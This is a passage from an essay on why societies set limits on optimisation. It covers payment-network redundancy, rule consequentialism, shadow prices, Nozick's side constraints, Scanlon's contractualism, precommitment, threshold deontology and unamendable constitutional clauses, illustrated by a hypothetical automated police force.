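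The coil fits the engineers' reply quite well, since its designers chose the length of cable to serve a second aim. The coil helps with control mainly because it is a physical object. Someone who wanted to remove the delay would have to go into the server room and disconnect the cable, whereas a programmer could remove a delay in software from anywhere. Cash has the same advantage over a bank account, because nobody can cancel a banknote from a distance.

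Traders who dislike the delay can also use any of more than a dozen other American exchanges, but people who dislike the rules of the only payment network have no alternative.

### What a second network costs

A second network that satisfies the one-component rule may do nothing about control.

| What shoppers can use | If one network breaks down | If Washington orders a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| One American card network | Nobody can pay | The person can't pay |
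| Two American card networks | People use the other | The person can't pay |
| One American card network and cash | People use cash | The person can use cash |

Visa and Mastercard have separate computers, so a fault in one seldom affects the other, but both have to obey American sanctions. A second network limits a government's control over payments only if it is outside that government's authority. Such a network can still be worse for its users. Russia built its own alternative to SWIFT, which protects Russian banks from foreign governments but makes their customers more dependent on the Russian government.

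Duplicate networks are expensive, partly because they lose the savings that led everyone to choose one hub. The European Central Bank estimated in 2012 that retail payments cost 13 European countries nearly 1 per cent of their national income, and that cash accounted for about half of this. Much of the cost of cash stays the same when people use it less. If machines, vans and counting centres cost £2 billion a year, a fall from 10 billion cash payments to 1 billion raises the cost of each payment from 20p to £2. Cash also helps people evade taxes, and a rival to SWIFT helps governments evade sanctions, including sanctions that most people would support.

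A duplicate is also of little use if hardly anyone joins it. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a payment channel called INSTEX so that European companies could trade with Iran despite American sanctions. Most companies were afraid of losing their American business, and INSTEX completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

Governments can use both arguments to justify the same spending. When the power failed in Spain and Portugal, many card terminals stopped working, but people with cash could still buy food. Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash in October 2024, partly in case its digital systems failed. The same law helps customers whose banks have closed their accounts, provided they have already withdrawn some cash.

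## How a limit on optimisation can be justified

Someone who wants the police to ask a judge before searching a house, or wants shops to keep accepting cash, presumably thinks that limit will make the country better off. A critic can reply that if leaving a system unoptimised is better than optimising it, then leaving it unoptimised is optimal, and the claim that some systems should not be optimised refutes itself.

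The usual justification is that a *standard* for judging arrangements differs from a *procedure* for making decisions within them. A football league may adopt the offside rule because it makes matches more exciting, but the referee still disallows an offside goal that would make a match more exciting. The philosopher George Berkeley applied the distinction to morality in 1712. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes his view that people should frame rules for the good of mankind, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule."

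Suppose that an official may ignore a limit whenever she thinks this would do more good, and that she is right nine times in ten. The country gains 1 each time she is right and loses 20 each time she is wrong. Over 100 such decisions it gains 90 and loses 200, so a flat ban on exceptions would be better, even though it would also block 90 good decisions. Someone who cares only about results can therefore support a rule that stops her from doing whatever she thinks would have the best results.

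This answer fails if the official is right more than 20 times in 21, or about 95 per cent of the time, because the country then does better by letting her ignore the ban. A ruler who never made mistakes would have no reason of this kind to accept any limit.

The answer also lets the people who design the limit optimise, since they choose it for its results. It doesn't support the strong claim that no single objective should govern the system. Anyone defending that claim has to deny, as Raz did, that a complete ranking of the options exists. Without a complete ranking, people can still know that a state with independent judges is better than one with a secret police.

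Tasioulas points out that people care about how somebody reaches a decision as well as about the result. A cancer patient may want only the most accurate diagnosis, whoever or whatever makes it, but a defendant loses something if a machine sentences him, even if the sentence is fair. If the critic added the value of a human judge to the objective and called the result optimal again, the objection would no longer count against anybody, because any choice is optimal under some objective.

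### What one more day would buy

Mathematicians can measure how much a constraint worsens the best achievable result. Suppose the police may hold terrorism suspects without charge for up to b days, and that holding them for x days prevents f(x) = 20√x serious crimes a year. The police use all b days, because every extra day prevents some crime.

Now imagine replacing the limit with a charge of λ for each day, measured in crimes. The police would add days until the next one prevented fewer crimes than it cost them, which happens where

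f′(x) = 10/√x = λ.

The charge that would make them stop at exactly b days is called the limit's *multiplier*, or *shadow price*. It is roughly the number of additional crimes one more day would prevent.

| Limit | Crimes prevented per year | Shadow price of one more day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 10 crimes |
| 4 days | 40 | 5 crimes |
| 16 days | 80 | 2.5 crimes |
| 25 days | 100 | 2 crimes |

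Legislators who think an additional day of detention is as bad as 2.5 crimes will set the limit at 16 days. If a wave of bombings then makes detention twice as useful, the shadow price at 16 days doubles to 5, and they will extend the limit to 64 days, where the shadow price is 2.5 again. Competition with a rival country can raise the shadow price of a military limit in the same way.

A limit that is relaxed once its shadow price is high enough is still part of a trade-off, whereas an absolute limit stays at 16 days however many crimes a seventeenth would prevent. Laufer and colleagues use the term *values-driven constraint* for one that guarantees some ethical or social minimum, which could be either kind of limit. Legislators who want an absolute limit can still calculate its shadow price, and voters have good reason to ask what it is.

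### An attack within days

Suppose a country of 50 million people learns that a group is about to release a germ that will kill 100,000 of them. The ordinary police can't find the group in time. An automated police force could find it by searching every phone and every home at once, but only if no court or parliament could interrupt the search. Its engineers think there is a 1 in 10 chance that nobody will be able to switch the force off afterwards.

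This limit can't be counted in days, so the government has to compare total harms. If it thinks a permanent unchecked police force would be as bad as 400,000 deaths, a 1 in 10 chance of creating one is as bad as 40,000 deaths. That is less than the 100,000 deaths on the other side of the comparison, so a government that weighs the limit against other harms will activate the force. There are at least four ways to justify a limit that might hold for longer.

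### The rules with the best results

Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether the best set of rules would allow it. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, examines the philosopher Brad Hooker's version. For Hooker, the best rules are those that would produce the most expected well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if nearly everybody in each new generation came to accept them. He counts the effort of teaching the rules against them, so they can't be too complicated. They include bans on lying, stealing and killing, and a clause that requires people to break the other rules when necessary to prevent a disaster.

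How great a disaster must be to justify breaking a rule depends on the rule. Woollard observes that saving one life is reason enough to break a promise but not to cut off somebody else's legs. Overriding a limit on police power would presumably require a much greater disaster than breaking a promise, but a great enough disaster would still justify it.

That point depends on how governments would use the exception. Suppose that over a century they would claim ten such emergencies, only one of them real. Switching the force on all ten times would carry a 65 per cent chance overall that it became permanent, which counts as about 260,000 deaths, to prevent an attack that would kill 100,000. The exception would therefore do more harm than good, even though switching the force on only in the real emergency would be worthwhile. If a court approved the true claim and only one of the false ones, the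 chance would fall to 19 per cent, which counts as 76,000 deaths, and the exception would be worth having.

A prime minister who knows her emergency is real may wonder why she should follow the rule. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes the philosopher Eric Wiland, who thinks it "rather arbitrary" to choose rules for the good they do and then refuse to judge acts the same way. Hooker replies that he accepts rule consequentialism because it fits people's considered moral convictions better than its rivals do, not because he starts from a duty to do the most good.

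Another reply appeals to character. *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* suggests that a judge whose character does the most good overall might be unable to cause an innocent person's death, even in the rare case where this would be best. A prime minister who could easily suspend the courts in a real emergency might also find it easy in a false one. This is a good reason to want leaders who hesitate, but it doesn't show that hesitating is right when the emergency is real.

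### Rights that a larger total can't outweigh

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought some acts are wrong even if they have the best results. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as *side constraints*, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal. In an example from Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights*, a sheriff can stop a riot that would kill ten innocent people by executing one innocent person. A sheriff trying to minimise the number of innocent people killed would carry out the execution, but a side constraint forbids it.

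Nozick argues that people lead separate lives. A patient may accept a painful operation because she will be healthier afterwards, but the man whom the sheriff executes gets nothing in return. No larger being called society suffers the loss and enjoys the gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* answers that a utilitarian needn't believe in one. She may think it rational to reduce the total harm, whoever suffers it, and regard the patient as the special case in which only one person is involved.

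Thomas Nagel defended a similar view during the Vietnam War in *War and Massacre* (1972). An absolutist, in Nagel's sense, tries to do good and prevent harm like anyone else, but will not deliberately kill harmless people to do so, even if that would prevent other murders. Critics say she cares more about her own moral purity than about other people's lives. Nagel replies that murder could compromise her purity only if it were already wrong for some other reason, and that reason is why she refuses to kill.

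Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has applied an absolute limit of this kind. A 2005 law let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court struck it down in 2006, partly because the state would be using innocent passengers as mere objects to save people on the ground. The judges thought this applied even if the passengers would soon have died anyway, but they didn't extend the objection to a plane carrying only the attackers. This distinction fits Nagel's principle that anyone who uses force against a person must be able to point to something about that person that makes it appropriate.

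In the germ emergency, a strict side constraint would stop the automated force from torturing a suspect's children. It is less clear whether it would stop the government from switching the force on. Doing so would risk a permanent tyranny without aiming at one, and a ban on every act that might lead to violating someone's rights would rule out driving a car. But if searching millions of homes without a warrant itself violates people's rights, a strict absolutist has to refuse to switch the force on and let 100,000 people die.

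That seems extreme for a house search. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises Nozick for moving from "to some extent" to "entirely". People's separateness may limit what others can do to them and still allow some small sacrifices. Nagel allowed an exception to his own absolutism when the reasons to break a restriction are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Preventing the germ attack might be a weighty enough reason, but warnings from spies are rarely certain enough.

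Side constraints work better as limits on what officials do to people than as limits on how much power an institution may have. The size of the institution still matters, because, as Nagel observes in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, the growth of political power has made massacres possible on a far larger scale than the crimes of private individuals.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, T. M. Scanlon (2025) connects the rightness of an act to principles that people could justify to one another. An act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, provided they were also looking for principles that others couldn't reasonably reject. The reasons for rejecting a principle must be personal, about how living under it would affect somebody's life.

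One such reason is what the philosopher John Stuart Mill called *security*. A woman doesn't want the police to search her house, and she also wants to be confident that they won't. An unjustified search harms one household, but a principle that permitted searches whenever they seemed useful would take that confidence away from everybody. Scanlon therefore thinks people have to consider the general effects of a principle as well as the results of each act.

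Scanlon uses this to answer an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Parfit thought Scanlon's theory would require the gift, because White has more to gain than Grey has to lose. Scanlon replies that if people could demand organs whenever they would benefit more, White could keep this one only until somebody else needed it more. Similarly, if a government may suspend the courts whenever this saves enough lives, the people it saves can't count on the courts the next time.

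Scanlon's limits allow exceptions. He thinks that someone may break a promise to meet a stranger's urgent need, but that nobody can specify in advance how urgent the need must be. Anyone considering an exception has to ask how much it would weaken people's ability to rely on promises. The need must therefore be more urgent than it would have to be if people compared only the harms and benefits of one act.

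The germ emergency is difficult for Scanlon because the answer depends on when people compare their reasons. Before the attack, each citizen has a 1 in 500 chance of being killed if the force stays off, and a 1 in 10 chance of living under its domination if it goes on. Many people could reasonably prefer the first risk, and protesters have accepted greater risks to bring down dictators. But someone who knew she would be killed would have a stronger complaint than any one survivor living under surveillance. If only that comparison mattered, her complaint would be decisive even if she were the only victim, and the government could remove its checks to prevent a single murder.

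Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds faults in both ways of comparing and proposes counting the harms people actually suffer together with the risks they have to live under. On that approach, the risk of a permanent force would weigh heavily, because it threatens the security of everyone in the country. Future citizens would have the same complaint but can't make it yet. The approach doesn't produce an exact answer, and Scanlon accepts that some moral questions may not have one.

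### Tied to the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain *precommitment*, in which a person restricts his own later choices because he expects to choose badly. A country that expects frightened voters to give up protections after an attack, and to regret it later, can act beforehand to make those protections hard to remove.

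This justification depends on a prediction that people will think less clearly when they want to break the limit than when they set it, and it fails if that prediction is wrong. The limit must also hold against the temptation it was meant to resist. The ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast, for example, would have been useless if they had come loose whenever he sincerely wanted to be free.

The case is different when nobody foresaw the emergency. If the ship had started to sink, Ulysses would have had a good reason to shout, but the crew couldn't have known that he wasn't shouting because of the Sirens. In the germ emergency, the limit should hold even though the fear of an attack is accurate this time, because the limit is meant to withstand that fear. The people who set it could have allowed for such cases by giving a calmer body, such as a court, the power to make an exception. A compulsory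 delay would also give people time to calm down, but it wouldn't help if the attack came before the delay ended.

Ulysses had a right to have himself tied up because he was the one who would be bound. Elster admitted in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that this is often not the case in politics, where the people who write constitutions may be trying mainly to bind others.

### How many lives are enough

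Few people would keep an absolute limit whatever the consequences. Some philosophers therefore hold a middle view, *threshold deontology*, in which certain acts are wrong even when they would do somewhat more good than harm, but become permissible once the harm they would prevent is great enough. Rawling's *Deontology* contrasts such constraints with absolute ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of torturing an innocent person, which might be wrong if it would save two lives but permissible if it would save a thousand. In some versions, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong.

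It is hard to explain why the threshold should be 1,000 lives and not 900 or 2,000. Any exact number also has strange results. Suppose a government may switch on the automated police only if at least 100,000 lives are in danger, and 99,999 are. It could meet the condition by sending one more person into the city, then use the police to save everybody, including the new arrival. In practice, a minister could meet it more easily by asking analysts for a higher estimate.

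Woollard thinks the lack of an exact number is not a defect. The philosopher Leonard Kahn imagined a demon who will torture eight million Londoners unless somebody tells a lie, and then reduced the number of victims one at a time. He argued that the best rules would specify exactly when the lie stopped being permissible. Woollard replies that people would find such rules very hard to learn, because they can't see a great moral difference between n victims and n − 1.

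Judges and police officers need clearer lines than that, and part of Scanlon's theory helps to explain why an arbitrary line can still bind them. If people need some rule to prevent a serious harm, and they already have a widely accepted one that is fair and not too burdensome, it is wrong to break it, even if another rule would have been just as good. For example, if a country has settled on 48 hours as the limit for holding a suspect without charge, a police chief can't defend holding someone for 60 by pointing out that the legislators could just as reasonably have chosen 72.

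In a single yes-or-no decision, a threshold works like a very high penalty, since both allow the limit to be broken when the gain exceeds some number. They differ in how that number is set. A penalty equals the harm that breaking the limit would do, so under a penalty the sheriff may kill one person to save two. A threshold is far higher than that harm, and its defenders have to explain how much higher without adding up harms and benefits in the usual way.

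A constitution can specify who decides instead of setting a number. Germany's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in parliament to declare that the country is under armed attack, and forbids obstructing the work of the Constitutional Court while the declaration is in force. Under such a rule, the government in the germ emergency might get wider search powers, but courts could still stop its police.

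### Clauses that no majority can amend

Some of Germany's limits are meant to be permanent. Article 79(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity, democracy, the rule of law or the country's division into federal states. The previous constitution had no such clause. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding and stormtroopers in the hall, parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution.

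A permanent limit takes a choice away from later generations, and people who value open-endedness usually object to that. Jefferson told Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not tie up its future. He proposed that laws should expire after 19 years because mortality tables showed that most adults alive at any time would be dead by then. Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as laws, and that people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. He also feared that frequent expiry would cause violent struggles between parties.

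A better reply to Jefferson is to distinguish limits that protect people's ability to change course from limits that protect a policy. Suppose that each generation has a 10 per cent chance of voting to abolish elections. On average, ten generations will get to choose their government. If an unamendable clause cuts the chance to 2 per cent, the average rises to 50. Each generation loses the option of abolishing elections, but 40 more generations keep all their other options.

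The Americans have tried to make policies permanent too. Their original constitution forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In March 1861 Congress proposed an amendment that would have prevented any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. Both clauses were meant to make a terrible mistake harder to correct.

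Many limits can block both abuses of power and worthwhile changes. Germany's federal states can obstruct a would-be dictator, but people might also have good reasons to abolish them one day, and no ordinary amendment can do this. However, Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, says in its last article that it will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new one. Lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution could drop the principles that the Basic Law protects from amendment.

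A permanent limit also depends on the people who enforce it. The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one term and forbade amending that limit. In 2015 Supreme Court judges set the limit aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández ran again in 2017 and won. An unamendable clause would probably not have stopped Hitler either, since he was already arresting the deputies who would have voted against him.

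### Who may set the limit

Delegates from the state parliaments wrote the Basic Law under Allied occupation, and voters never approved it in a referendum. It therefore fits poorly with the view that only the people who will live under a limit may set it. Scanlon's theory bases morality on the reasons people have, not on an agreement, and he now regrets calling it "contractualism" because the name suggests otherwise. On this theory, a limit that voters never approved can still be one that everybody has good reason to accept.

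A limit can also be justified without everyone's actual agreement, since requiring such agreement would give a veto to anyone with something to lose. Scanlon makes a related objection to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who held that every citizen must have sufficient reason, by his own values, to prefer a rule to having no rule. One person who cared nothing for the poor could then block any duty to help them. Likewise, a chief of secret police who judged a rule by his own values alone might see no reason to accept a court that could overrule him.

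Under Scanlon's test, the chief would have to consider the reasons of the people he arrests. He has reason to reject the court because he would lose power, but they have reason to want it because they could otherwise lose their freedom without appeal. The same comparison helps distinguish a justified limit from a vested interest. Planning rules that homeowners use to block new flats would often fail the test, but a rule that keeps flats off a flood plain would pass easily.

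A limit is also more credible if the people who set it expect to be bound by it. One test is whether they would still want it if their opponents were in power. Chile's 1980 constitution, written by General Augusto Pinochet's military government, prevented elected presidents from freely dismissing the commanders of the armed forces. The rule was formally a check on the president, but it protected Pinochet himself, who commanded the army until 1998, eight years after he left the presidency. He is unlikely to have wanted a socialist general to have the same protection. Chile restored the president's power of dismissal in 2005.

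Companies can set limits too, but voters can't remove their executives. This was one difficulty with Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon. Tasioulas objects more generally that corporate, bureaucratic and political elites already decide which values go into AI systems, often with little democratic control.

Courts are the hardest case, because the judges who enforce a limit can also gain power from it. In 1973 India's Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to six that parliament could not amend the constitution's "basic structure", although the text contains no such limit. The court has since used the doctrine to protect free elections and, in 2015, to strike down an amendment that would have ended senior judges' control over the appointment of new ones. The judges said they were defending the courts' independence, which is a real check on the government, but they were also defending their own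 power, and nobody could overrule them. Germany reduces this danger by having the two houses of its parliament choose the constitutional judges, who each serve a single 12-year term.
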